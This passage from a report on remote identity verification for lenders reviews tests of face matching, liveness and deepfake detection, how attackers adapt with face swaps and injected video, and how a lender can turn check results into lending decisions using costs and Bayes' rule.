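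The figures for attacks are worst cases. Incode explains that DHS published only the result for the type of attack that worked best against each system. Paravision, which made passive 9, says that the next-best passive system, which was Incode's, accepted eight times as many attacks, which would be about 14%.

For a bank, the worst-case figure of 14% is more useful than an average across all attacks, because attackers can keep trying until they find a type of attack that works. Incode encourages buyers to consider more than this figure, which is not the share of all attacks that would get through.

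It also protects buyers against selective announcements. The vendor Aware entered one active and one passive system. Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* repeats the company's statement that the active system blocked every class A and B attack and the passive system blocked every class C attack. Both results may be real achievements, but a bank can't learn from them how the active system handled class C or how the passive system handled A and B.

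Certificates need similarly careful interpretation. Incode reports that a few months after the Rally, its software passed a commercial laboratory's hardest test, accepting 0% of attacks and refusing 0% of genuine people. The company had retrained the software in between, which may explain some of the improvement. But the laboratory used different attacks and different people, so the two results don't show how much of the drop from 14% to zero came from better software and how much from an easier test.

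Injection was apparently not part of Phase 3. It isn't in DHS's description of the attacks, and the standard for testing liveness checks, BSI's *Information technology. Biometric presentation attack detection. Testing and reporting*, covers only attacks at the camera. Even active 2's perfect score therefore doesn't show how it would handle injected video. Incode has listed "injection attack resistance" among the goals it met in Phase 2. That claim is hard to reconcile with Biometric Update's report on the phase, which describes only genuine and fraudulent documents, and it would not be evidence about faces anyway. A separate European specification, iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection tests.

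### Random gestures against injected face swaps

Firc, Drtil and colleagues at Brno University of Technology tested a liveness check against injection attacks in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). They used live face swaps, in which software replaces the face of the person at the camera with someone else's as they move.

A gesture check can help expose a live face swap by making the software generate a difficult view, such as a face seen from the side or partly behind a hand. These views are harder to generate convincingly, and a separate detector can then look for flaws. Requiring movement alone is not enough, because the person behind the swap can turn or smile on request and the false face will follow.

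Six volunteers each recorded 6 sessions as themselves and 12 as somebody else, for a total of 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then carried out a random series of actions, usually six. The detector had not been trained on either of the two face-swap programs in the study.

The detector's AUC, the chance that it rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session, was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 across the gestures. The complete system, which also required the volunteer to finish each gesture in time, accepted 2.8% of the attacks and refused 11.1% of the genuine sessions.

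These percentages come from very few errors. The system accepted two of 72 attacks and refused four of 36 genuine sessions. If every session were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.3% to 10% for accepted attacks and 3% to 26% for refusals. The refusal range runs from a rate a bank could tolerate to one that would turn away about one in four genuine customers.

The real uncertainty is larger because the sessions all used the same six faces and so were not independent. If all four refusals came from one volunteer, the software would have a serious problem with one person in six and no particular problem with the other five. If they came from four different people, each would have failed one session out of six, and a second attempt might usually succeed. The difference matters to a bank, but even if it knew which had occurred, six people would be far too few to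 estimate how many of its customers have faces the software tends to refuse.

All six came from one broad ethnic group and were between 24 and 51 years old. They sat in daylight in front of a webcam, so the study doesn't cover the dark rooms and varied phones that caused major problems for the systems Howard and colleagues tested. The researchers also discarded sessions that ran out of time, without recording how many. In practice, running out of time on a gesture would get a genuine applicant refused or an attacker stopped, so including those sessions might have changed both error rates.

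The AUC result is sturdier. When Firc and colleagues left out each volunteer in turn, the AUC stayed between 0.983 and 0.998, so no single person was responsible for the result. But some of the gain may come from using more video rather than from the gestures. The first figure is based on two seconds of video, while the second is an average over several longer actions, and averaging more evidence usually makes a noisy detector more accurate. A fairer comparison would have had the volunteers hold still for as long as the gestures took.

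Turning or leaning the head improved the AUC against both face-swapping programs, but the gains could be due to chance. Facial expressions made no clear difference, and covering part of the face made one program's swaps harder to spot. The study is good evidence that a random series of gestures can help against injected video, but it isn't enough to choose the gestures or predict a bank's error rates.

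Response time was a weaker clue. Attack sessions took longer to satisfy the check for all six volunteers, typically by about a second, and the average delay alone gave an AUC of 0.732. Part of that delay is the time the computer needs to generate and deliver the fake video, so faster equipment could shorten it. A genuine applicant's slow phone might also cause a similar delay.

### Comparing the video with a registered photo

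The Brno detector didn't use the portrait on the applicant's document, which the bank already has. In 2025, Amada and colleagues proposed comparing that portrait with the whole video instead of a single selfie.

Their detector uses the same kind of network as an ordinary face match, written *f* here, to turn each face into a list of numbers. For each frame of the video, *xₜ*, the detector computes two differences:

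registered difference = *f*(*xₜ*) − *f*(*x*ᵣ)

change over time = *f*(*xₜ₊₁*) − *f*(*xₜ*)

Here *x*ᵣ is the registered photo. In a genuine video the person stays the same, so the lists should differ only because of lighting, angle and expression. A deepfake generates the face again for every frame, which can make the apparent identity vary slightly. A second network is trained on genuine and fake videos to recognise this variation. An ordinary face match would miss the variation because it compares only two images.

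The detector reached an AUC of 0.957 on a Korean collection of videos of people who were not in the training set. The registered photo contributed little to this result. In a separate comparison, the detector had an AUC of 0.942 using only changes over time, and adding the difference from the registered photo raised it to 0.954.

On three unfamiliar collections, the new detector's AUC dropped to 0.759, 0.853 and 0.802. An older method that examines single frames for signs of blending, trained on the same Korean videos, scored 0.837, 0.927 and 0.802, so the new detector was worse on two collections and level on the third. Choosing video frames at random instead of in sequence raised the new detector's score to 0.942 on the second collection and 0.912 on the third, but slightly lowered it on the first. A bank couldn't know in advance which collection its attackers' videos would resemble.

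The new detector's main advantage was with poor-quality pictures. Under the heaviest blur, its AUC on the first unfamiliar dataset fell by only about four points, to roughly 0.72. The older method's fell by 29 points, to about 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. This advantage is useful because blurry selfies are common and an attacker can easily send one on purpose.

The test was easier than a bank's task because the registered photos came from other videos of the same people, whereas a bank would have a small printed portrait photographed through plastic. Like an ordinary face match, the detector would also find no mismatch if a forger had put the applicant's own photograph on the card.

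Amada and colleagues report AUC but not the share of attacks accepted or the share of genuine people refused at a fixed threshold, so a bank can't tell from their results how many customers it would lose by using the method.

### How often the whole process refuses genuine people

An applicant has to pass every check, so refusals add up. If a document check, a face match and a liveness check each independently refuse 5% of genuine applicants, together they refuse about 14%.

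Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) found something close to this when they tested complete systems on the public for *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. They worked with the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US federal agencies. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people photographed their identity cards and took selfies on their own phones, wherever they were, repeating the process for each of five commercial systems.

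The best system refused 10.5% of these genuine people. Three others refused between 14% and 16%, and the fifth refused 53.1%. The researchers replaced the systems' real names with animal names, and the fifth is called Hedgehog.

Two of the systems, Dingo and Wombat, treated some groups differently. Dingo refused 15.8% of people overall, but more than 21% of Black participants and more than 21% of people with the darkest skin tones. Wombat refused 14.6% of people overall, but fewer than 10% of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders.

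The remaining three showed no statistically detectable differences, but this is limited reassurance because the study's margin of error was 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the system. Badger refused 14.3% of participants overall and could have refused up to 22% of any one group without failing the test. Only 576 participants were in the darkest skin-tone group, and three systems came close to the upper limit for that group. Hedgehog refused about half of all participants but counted as even-handed by this measure because its refusal rates did not differ detectably between groups.

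The true refusal rates may have been even higher, because Fatima and colleagues excluded people who gave up partway through, whom a bank would lose as customers. Some gave up for technical reasons, and the group as a whole may have been less comfortable with the technology.

Newer tests show that the individual checks can do much better. In the Rally, the lowest refusal rates were below 0.1% for face matching, 0.6% for documents and below 0.5% for liveness. A chain of those three checks would refuse little more than 1% of genuine people, but its document checker accepted 13.8% of forgeries. The Rally's volunteers also came to a test facility, while the GSA's were on their own, so the gap between 10.5% and 1% does not measure progress. Sirotin said that a couple of vendors in Phase 1 had trouble extracting portraits in ways linked to demographics, but that most had consistently low failure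 rates across demographic groups.

Whole systems performed worse in a DHS analysis published in 2025, which covered 3,024 combinations of liveness, face-matching and document checks. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use, according to SAIC. Most of these combinations are probably not sold as products, since pairing every check with every other produces many poor combinations. Even so, a bank that buys its three checks separately, relying on each vendor's claims, has no good reason to assume it has picked one of the few good combinations.

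The GSA study did not report how many fraudulent applicants the five systems accepted. The agency has since encountered that error at Login.gov, the identity service it runs for other agencies. Login.gov began offering checks in line with NIST's guidelines in October 2024. By May 2025 its anti-fraud team had investigated a set of suspect accounts that had passed those checks and found signs of fraud in all of them, according to congressional testimony by Cruz Cain (2026), in *Identity Verification*. The testimony shows that a service can follow the guidelines and still let fraudulent accounts through, but it doesn't give the number of attempts, so a false acceptance rate can't be calculated from it.

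### The best and worst results

The rows for gestures and registered photos come from the developers of those methods. Outside testers produced the other results, although vendors supplied some of the exact figures for the Rally. Which row matters most to a bank depends partly on what each error costs it.

| Check | Best result | Worst result | Untested or unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match, 16 systems in the Rally | About 1 false match in 300,000; under 0.08% of genuine people refused | Three systems refused over half of genuine people | Deepfakes made to resemble the document photo |
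| Document check, 7 systems in the Rally | System 6 accepted under 5.7% of forgeries and met the threshold for refusals | System 4 accepted over 10% of forgeries and refused over 97% of genuine documents | Documents from outside the US |
| Passive liveness, 12 systems in the Rally and 9 tested by Howard and colleagues | 1.7% of attacks accepted; under 0.5% of genuine people refused | 66% of genuine people refused in low light on one phone | Injection |
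| Active liveness, 6 systems in the Rally | No attacks accepted; 6% of genuine people refused | One system came last on every measure | Injection |
| Random gestures against injected face swaps, 1 system tested by Firc and colleagues | 2.8% of attacks accepted; 11.1% of genuine sessions refused | Only one system tested | Phones, poor light and a larger, more varied group of people |
| Comparison with a registered photo, 1 detector by Amada and colleagues | AUC of 0.957 on familiar kinds of video | AUC of 0.759 on unfamiliar video | Both error rates at a fixed threshold; photos from real documents |
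| Whole process, 5 systems tested by Fatima and colleagues | 10.5% of genuine people refused | 53.1% of genuine people refused | Share of fabricated applicants accepted |

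## Keeping the checks current as attackers adapt

An error rate applies only to one version of a check and the attacks of one period. If attackers change their methods, a bank's false acceptance rate can rise even though its software stays the same. FATF warns that detection techniques "can quickly become obsolete", and reports that authorities in one country speak of a "technological arms race".

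### From still photographs to the capture channel

Verifiers added liveness checks because a face match alone will accept a good photograph of the right person. Attackers responded with generated video that could blink and turn its head, and later with live face swaps. Some also moved from presentation attacks, which show a fake to the camera, to injection attacks, which bypass the camera and feed fake images directly into the system. Most recently, verifiers have responded by checking the device and the capture channel, the path the picture takes from the lens to the bank.

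*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested liveness checks when they had fallen well behind attackers. It introduced a testing framework called LiveBugger and used it on services from six large vendors, most of them prominent in the Chinese market. Every fake started from a single photo of the victim. Only two vendors ran any deepfake detection. Five offered a check that uses a short video of the applicant and doesn't require them to do anything. The most successful fakes passed each of these checks at least 40% of the time, and passed one vendor's more than 90% of the time.

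Random challenges added little. Most of the vendors that asked applicants to read out digits never compared the sound with the movement of the lips, and requests for head movements stopped few additional fakes. One vendor's deepfake detector passed about 60% of the videos made by one method but only 37% of genuine ones, so a bank would have done better to reverse its answers. (The genuine videos came from a research collection, which may explain part of that.)

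Those success rates are now out of date, since attackers and vendors have had four years to replace their software. After Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses, one vendor said it was working on deepfake detection. Newer designs, such as the one in the Brno experiment, ask for a gesture mainly to expose flaws in the picture.

Researchers have also developed ways to check that video comes from a real camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a way to recognise software that imitates a camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* describes a check that uses the phone's motion sensors. A handheld phone moves slightly during a selfie, but when video is injected, the sensors may record no movement, or movement that doesn't match the picture.

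A bank still needs its older checks when it adds new ones. If a channel check blocks injected video, an attacker can go back to holding a screen or wearing a mask in front of a real camera, and the older liveness checks catch those attacks.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

Developers train a deepfake detector on examples labelled genuine or fake. The detector learns whatever separates the two groups most easily, often a trace left by the particular software that made the fakes, such as a seam around a swapped face or a slight flicker between frames. A new generator leaves different or fainter traces, so the detector misses them and classifies the fake as genuine.

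For example, some detectors of forged documents look for the abrupt edges left by cutting and pasting, but face-swapping software blends the edges of the new portrait into the document. Das and colleagues report that when face-swapped documents were submitted digitally, the average of such detectors' error rates on forged and genuine documents was between 37% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

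The best-known measurement of the problem comes from Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly manipulated in 2024, and ran published detectors on them. Compared with the detectors' original test data, AUC was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Because guessing scores 0.5, a detector that loses half of a nearly perfect AUC has lost everything. (The scores listed for the three video detectors imply a fall of about 41%, not 50%, but two of the three still ended up at 0.50 and 0.51.)

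Retraining on newer examples helped, as expected if unfamiliar traces were the cause. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other clips. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the gap shrank to about 5%. The best retrained video detector reached an AUC of 0.82, roughly level with the best commercial product's 0.79, and no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

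New generators did not cause all of the shortfall. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) more carefully chose the training settings for one of the image methods that had done badly even after retraining. Its accuracy rose from about 63% to 81%, just below the best commercial detector's 82%. The collection was also unusually hard, because people tend to flag the items they can't judge for themselves.

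*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier benchmark. Human viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes.

All nine detectors were trained on the same 2019 collection of face manipulations. DF26 is therefore good evidence of what happens when a detector isn't updated, but much weaker evidence about updated detectors. Its clips also show speeches and interviews generated from scratch, rather than face swaps in an identity check.

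A bank can't keep its checks current just by buying the detector that leads a public ranking. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that seven detectors had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, on nine sources of recent video. Six of them also had scores on the same older benchmark, and their old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.26.

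Making an old detector more sensitive doesn't work either, because it then flags too many genuine photos. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve image detectors on genuine smartphone photos, using 9,115 photos for all but one detector. Several detectors flagged at most 11% of the genuine photos when their thresholds were set using old fakes, but between 17% and 91% when the thresholds were set by the same rule using modern fakes. At a threshold that flags 5% of genuine images, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the modern fakes.

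Nearly all of those photos came from phones released before 2021. Newer phones process pictures more heavily, which might make genuine selfies look even more artificial to a detector, but the study has too few photos from these phones to tell.

### A gesture that stopped helping

Challenges can also become less effective over time. An earlier study that Firc and colleagues cite found that covering part of the face was an effective challenge against the face swaps of 2022. In the Brno experiment, however, the gesture made one of the two programs harder to detect. The detector's AUC against that program was 0.910 while volunteers held still and 0.840 while they covered part of their face.

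The two figures come from different moments in the same sessions, so they don't measure a decline over time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.017 to 0.180, but this was one of eight comparisons, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. Firc and colleagues also caution that they can't identify the cause. They left the program's countermeasure for covered faces on in every session, so they have no sessions without it to compare.

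Covering the face did, however, produce the largest difference in response time between attacks and genuine sessions, with an AUC of 0.800 from timing alone. A bank should therefore consider both the picture scores and the timing before dropping the gesture.

### Whether liveness checks are finished

Some language in this field suggests that examining a face on video is now pointless. DF26's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, describes an era in which "evidence no longer guarantees authenticity".

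The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime*, published in January 2026, gives a less dramatic picture. It reviewed 17 face-swapping programs. Five worked in real time, and three of those could feed a live check. Six of the 17 preserved fine facial expressions, and only two had enhanced methods for blending faces or coping with poor light. It also reviewed eight programs for injecting video. Most struggled to stay in sync with random prompts, and most seemed unlikely to defeat modern checks reliably.

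This evidence is weaker than the exact counts make it seem. The Forum based its findings on face swapping on the programs' websites and documentation and did not run the programs. Sellers may exaggerate what their programs can do, and developers of entertainment apps have no reason to mention identity checks. The Forum also stopped collecting programs in April 2025, so its sample is more than a year and a half old.

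Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of risk, because attackers don't choose their software at random. If only one program in 17 works well, they will use that one.

Still, the review points to a difference between a bank's task and the tests on recent generated video. A DF26 clip only had to look right for five seconds, while an attacker facing a good live check has to present the right face, respond to unpredictable requests without much delay, and get the video past the checks on the device, all in one session. This suggests that liveness checks still stop many attacks, but that a bank shouldn't rely on one that examines only the picture.

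FATF describes one country whose authorities encourage firms to use active and passive liveness checks together. In the Rally, the two systems that met every threshold accepted 1.7% and 3.3% of attacks. If their errors were independent, requiring applicants to pass both would let through roughly 0.06% of attacks but refuse roughly 5% of genuine people, some ten times as many as the passive system alone. The errors probably aren't independent, since a very good fake is likely to fool both systems.

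### When an attempt pays

A check doesn't have to catch every attack to stop people attacking. It has to catch enough of them to make the work unprofitable. Let *d* be the detection rate, *g* the attacker's gain from a successful application and *k* the cost of each attempt. An attempt pays on average while

(1 − *d*)*g* > *k*

To deter attackers, a bank needs *d*, the share of attempts it detects, to be above 1 − *k*/*g*, where *k* is the cost of an attempt and *g* is the value of a success. If a success is worth $2,000 and an attempt costs $200, the bank has to detect more than 90% of attempts. If the cost falls to $20, it has to detect more than 99%.

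If a bank detects 95% of fraudulent applications, an attacker might still bring in $100 per attempt on average, counting failures. When AI reduces the cost of an attempt from $200 to $20, the attacker goes from losing $100 to making $80 on average. The bank can then go from having few attackers to many while its detection rate stays the same, so it would not anticipate the increase if it monitored only that rate.

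A gain of $2,000 is realistic. Based on police figures, the Hong Kong group arrested in April 2025 took an average of about $2,500 per application, counting failed applications but not anything it earned by laundering money.

The cost per attempt also falls with repetition. If an attacker pays *F* once for software and *v* for each attempt, then over *n* attempts

*k* = *v* + *F*/*n*

The Forum found commercial injection programs priced from about $10 to $3,000. Suppose an attacker buys the most expensive one and everything else costs $10 per attempt. Over 10 attempts, the cost per attempt, *k*, is $310, and the bank needs to detect 84.5% of attempts. Over 300 attempts, *k* is $20, and the bank needs to detect 99%. Recognising linked applications and stopping a group early can therefore deter attackers as much as a better detector can. But *n* counts attempts at every bank, and the Hong Kong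 group of 2023 applied to 20 firms, so one bank acting alone can't do much to limit *n*.

The condition is too optimistic in one respect, because an attempt that loses money can still be worth making if it reveals a method that works. Deterrence therefore depends on the bank's worst *d* across all types of attack.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of contest for two decades. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) treats detection as a game in which an adversary spends resources to alter the data that a classifier examines, and the classifier's designer plans for those alterations. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2016) covers a related problem in which the decision-maker sets a rule first, and people who know the rule then change what they present if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense.

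A bank is better off relying on evidence that is hard to fake, even if something easier to fake predicted fraud better in last year's data, because the easily faked signal will lose its value once attackers learn that the bank uses it.

This is also a reason to be careful with the FCA's suggestion that "suspicious perfection" may replace anomalies as the main sign of crime. The FCA presents the document containing this idea as neither prediction nor guidance. Fabricated files may well be too tidy at present, with flawless photos and documents that agree on every detail. But an attacker can easily add a misspelt street name or some glare, and many honest applicants submit tidy files because they are careful. Perfection might justify a closer look, but a bank shouldn't refuse anyone because of it.

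Its more useful suggestion is to raise the cost of faking credibility until crime is no longer profitable, which amounts to increasing *k*. A bank can also reduce *g*, mainly through credit limits.

### A maintenance routine

To stay above the required detection rate, a bank needs a regular supply of recent attacks to train and test on. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) gives some evidence that this works. Miyachi and Uys's company, BitMind, runs a contest that pays people to produce fakes that fool current detectors, and uses the results to update its own. On media from generators the oldest version had not trained on, later versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

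The test comes from the vendor, and the later versions of the detector may have been trained on samples from some of those generators. The results therefore support keeping detectors up to date, but don't show that an up-to-date detector can recognise fakes from a generator that wasn't in its training data. To measure that, a bank or its vendor should leave all samples from one or two generators out of training and use them only for testing.

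Miyachi and Uys also report a much weaker result on the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. At a threshold that flags 1% of genuine items, their detector caught 24% of the fakes. That rate alone would deter almost nobody, although the detector's AUC of 0.822 on the same videos sounds far better.

The bank's own customer accounts provide further evidence, but it arrives late. *Synthetic identity fraud*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, passes on advice from the trade association UK Finance to keep monitoring accounts after they open, partly because synthetic identities may lie dormant. This delay can make a recent period look safer than it was. Suppose 30 fabricated accounts are opened every quarter, and the bank discovers 40% of them within three months and 90% within a year. It will know of 27 from a quarter that ended a year ago but only 12 from a quarter that ended three months ago, so fraud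 will seem to have fallen by more than half.

The bank should therefore give each period the same amount of time for fraud to surface before comparing them, for example by counting only the fraud it had discovered by three months after each period ended. It should also audit some of its refusals, because refused applicants never produce an outcome that would show whether the refusal was wrong.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes how retraining on false examples can gradually shift a fraud or credit model's decision boundary. At a bank, this could happen without any special effort by the attacker. If dormant fabricated accounts enter the training data as good customers, the next version of the model will be more likely to accept similar applicants. A sensible precaution is to keep a separate set of cases whose identities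 the bank has confirmed with strong evidence, and to reject any new version that performs worse on it.

Between retraining rounds, automatic alarms can monitor for drift, meaning a change in the applications or in how well the checks handle them. An alarm based on the share of applications flagged can miss the worst case, in which fabricated applications increase while the check catches a smaller share of them. If 0.5% of applications are fabricated and the check catches 90% of them, it catches fabrications in 0.45% of all applications. If the fabricated share doubles to 1% and the check catches only 45%, that figure is still 0.45%. The flag rate barely changes, but the share of applications that are fabricated and get through rises elevenfold, from 0.05% to 0.55%.

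An alarm should therefore also cover the spread of detector scores, response times, refusals for each phone model and the number of applications that share a device. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) proposes estimating how well a detector works on a new generator before anyone has labelled the fakes. In its test of 21 generators from 2016 to 2024, how far the detector's confidence could be trusted depended on whether it could tell a generator's fakes from genuine material, and the generator's age had no significant independent effect. A bank that retests only on fixed dates could miss a sudden failure, or spend money checking a detector that still works.

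Retesting makes most sense after an alarm, a software update, or the release of a generator whose results are noticeably different. Each test also has to be large enough. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a check stops more than 99% of one type of attack takes about 300 attempts, all of them blocked. The Brno study's 72 attacks were far too few to show that attackers would be deterred at $20 an attempt.

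The Forum also recommends regular simulated attacks. It asks fraud teams to send confirmed outcomes to their vendors, because vendors can't learn from the fakes they missed unless a bank reports them.

### What the technical standards cover

Retests are easier to compare when laboratories follow the same standard, because they count errors in the same way. The four most important documents here serve different purposes.

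| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Testing and reporting for checks against photos, screens, masks and other presentation attacks | Injected video |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Testing for checks against injected video, including tests with genuine users | Attacks in front of the camera, which ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers |
| ETSI TS 119 461 | Identity checks for European trust services, such as electronic signatures | Rules for lenders in general |
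| NIST SP 800-63-4 | The whole identity-proofing process, with limits on some error rates | A laboratory method for testing injection |

A pass under ISO/IEC 30107-3, however good the result, does not show that a vendor can defend against injection attacks. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics*, CEN/TS 18099 fills this gap by defining injection methods and a way to evaluate defences against them, and the current version of the ETSI document requires independent tests under that specification.

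Some injection tests do not follow the full specification, and vendors' brochures may not make this clear. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* describes its simulated attacks as a first benchmark, not a complete CEN/TS 18099 evaluation.

A pass also applies only to the software version the laboratory tested and the attacks it used. Before relying on a certificate, a bank should ask for the test date, the software version, the types of attack and the number of attempts of each type. If the vendor has updated its software since the test, or a new kind of face swap has appeared, the bank needs a new test.

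## Deciding whether to accept, refuse or ask for more evidence

The same failed selfie check might justify refusing a $50,000 loan but not a $50 overdraft. Before acting on a result, a lender has to combine it with how common fabricated applicants are and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### From a check result to a probability

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that an applicant is fabricated divided by the probability that the applicant is genuine. If *p*, the share of applications that are fabricated, is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99.

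Suppose an applicant gets some result *R*, such as a failed check. Of all applications, a share *p* × P(*R* | fabricated) are fabricated and get that result, while a share (1 − *p*) × P(*R* | genuine) are genuine and get it. Dividing one by the other gives the odds for an applicant with result *R*:

odds after the check = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [P(*R* | fabricated) / P(*R* | genuine)]

This is Bayes' rule. The left-hand bracket is the prior odds, which are the odds before the check that the applicant is fabricated. The right-hand bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is from a fabricated applicant than from a genuine one.

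For example, a lender might receive 10,000 applications for the $5,000 loan described earlier. It assumes 1% are fabricated, the starting estimate suggested above for a fast online lender. Its check has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false refusal rate of 5%.

| Result | Genuine | Fabricated | Fabricated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9,405 | 10 | 0.11% |
| Fail | 495 | 90 | 15.4% |

A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds that the identity is fake from 1:99 to 18:99. A pass has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The check is fairly good, but more than five in six of the people it flags are genuine because genuine applicants far outnumber fake ones.

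Many products return a percentage instead of a pass or fail. That percentage depends on a prior, the share of fakes in the data the software learned from. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for replacing one prior with another. In terms of odds, the formula divides the software's result by the old prior odds and multiplies it by the new ones. If software trained on equal numbers of fakes and genuine files returns "90% fake", the odds are 9 to 1 in its training data but only 9 to 99, or about 8%, at this lender, where 1% of files are fake. The correction assumes that fakes and genuine files each look as they did in training, so it can't correct the score for a new kind of fake.

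### When a loan makes money

Let *q* be the probability that an applicant is fabricated, given the result of the check. If *G* is the lender's profit on a genuine borrower and *L* its loss on a fabricated one, then on average a loan earns

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

A refusal earns nothing. The lender should therefore lend when

*q* / (1 − *q*) < *G* / *L*

Suppose the lender makes $200 on a genuine borrower and loses the whole $5,000 on a fabricated one. *G*/*L* is 0.04, so lending breaks even when the chance that the applicant is fabricated is about 3.8%. An applicant who passed has a 0.11% chance of being fabricated, and lending to that person would earn about $194 on average. An applicant who failed has a 15.4% chance, and lending to that person would lose about $600 on average.

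The lender should not lend to flagged applicants straight away, even though most of them are genuine, because one fabricated borrower wipes out the profit from 25 genuine ones. It doesn't have to believe that any particular applicant is a fraud to hold off on lending.

Elkan makes the same point about card payments, using example figures. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a genuine one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With those figures, refusing a $100 payment is worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, while for a $5,000 payment the threshold is about 2.3%.

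Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used German credit dataset came with a table in which refusing a good customer costs 1 and approving one costs 0. He objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant is, so the profit should appear under approval. The table still leads to the right decisions, because only the difference between approving and refusing matters. But counting the profit in both places would distort that difference. If the lender credited itself with $200 for each genuine borrower it approved and also charged itself $200 for each one it refused, its threshold would rise from 3.8% to 7.4%, and it would make loans that lose money.

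### What a further check is worth

The lender can also postpone the decision and ask for more evidence. If it puts the 585 flagged applicants through another check with the same error rates, and that check's mistakes are independent of the first's, about 470 of the 495 genuine applicants pass, along with 9 of the 90 fabricated ones. An applicant who failed once and then passed has a 1.9% chance of being fabricated, which is below the threshold, so the lender lends. It makes about $94,000 on the genuine borrowers and loses $45,000 on the fabricated ones.

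The further check gains the lender about $84 per flagged applicant, so the lender should not pay more than that for it. The cost includes the profit lost when genuine applicants give up after receiving another request. If a fifth of them give up and every fabricated applicant persists, the check is worth only about $52 per flagged applicant. Even a perfect check would be worth no more than $169, because that is the most profit the lender could make, on average, from each flagged applicant.

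The same check is worth nothing for the 9,415 applicants who passed, because it could not change the decision. If one of them failed this check, the probability of fabrication would rise to 1.9%, and the lender would still lend.

In pattern recognition, software that can decline to classify a case has a "reject option". To "reject" a case in this sense means to leave it undecided, not to refuse the loan. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for using this option, which is to decide only if the most likely answer is probable enough. The probability required depends on how harmful an error would be compared with leaving the case undecided.

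Chow's rule treats the two errors alike, so cases near 50% are the ones to leave open. A lender's errors have very different costs, which moves the undecided zone. Below 3.8% the lender would otherwise lend, and the further check gains 0.9*qL* from fabricated applicants it stops but loses 0.05(1 − *q*)*G* from genuine ones it refuses. Above 3.8% the lender would otherwise refuse, and the check gains 0.95(1 − *q*)*G* but loses 0.1*qL*. If the check costs $20, this gives three zones:

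| Probability of fabrication | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.7% | Lend |
| About 0.7% to 25% | Ask for the further check |
| Above about 25% | Refuse |

An applicant with a 50% chance of being fabricated isn't worth checking again, even though this is the most uncertain case. Passing the check would lower that chance to 9.5%, which is still high enough that the lender would refuse.

### When fakes pass as often as real people

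Now suppose that attackers get a face swap that passes the check 95% of the time, as often as a genuine applicant does. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 for a pass and 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 for a fail. The probability that the applicant is fabricated therefore stays at 1% whatever the result.

Since 1% is below the 3.8% threshold, the lender should lend to everybody, including applicants who fail the check. A fail no longer helps distinguish fake applicants from real ones, and each loan is worth $148 on average, so the lender would lose that amount on average each time it refused somebody because of the check.

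The decision now depends entirely on the prior and the stakes, so it can change even when nothing in an individual file does. If a fabricated borrower cost $20,000 instead of $5,000, with the same $200 profit on a genuine one, the threshold would be just under 1% and the lender should refuse everybody. Even at $5,000, it should stop lending on these terms in a month when one group's applications push the fabricated share to 4.8%, as in the small lender's case above, because the average loan would then lose about $50.

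A check becomes useless for this decision well before its likelihood ratio falls to 1. If 1% of applicants are fabricated and the check fails 5% of real applicants, a fail no longer justifies refusal once fakes pass more than about 80% of the time. At the 68% success rate of the Hong Kong group arrested in April 2025, an applicant who failed would have a 6% chance of being fabricated, and refusing would still be right.

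But lending to everybody only works in the short term, because more attackers will apply once their attempts stop failing. The lender should expect its prior to rise past 3.8%, and it needs a different kind of evidence before that happens.

### Two checks that the same fake can fool

Adding another check of the same kind may not help. The likelihood ratio for two results, *A* and *B*, is

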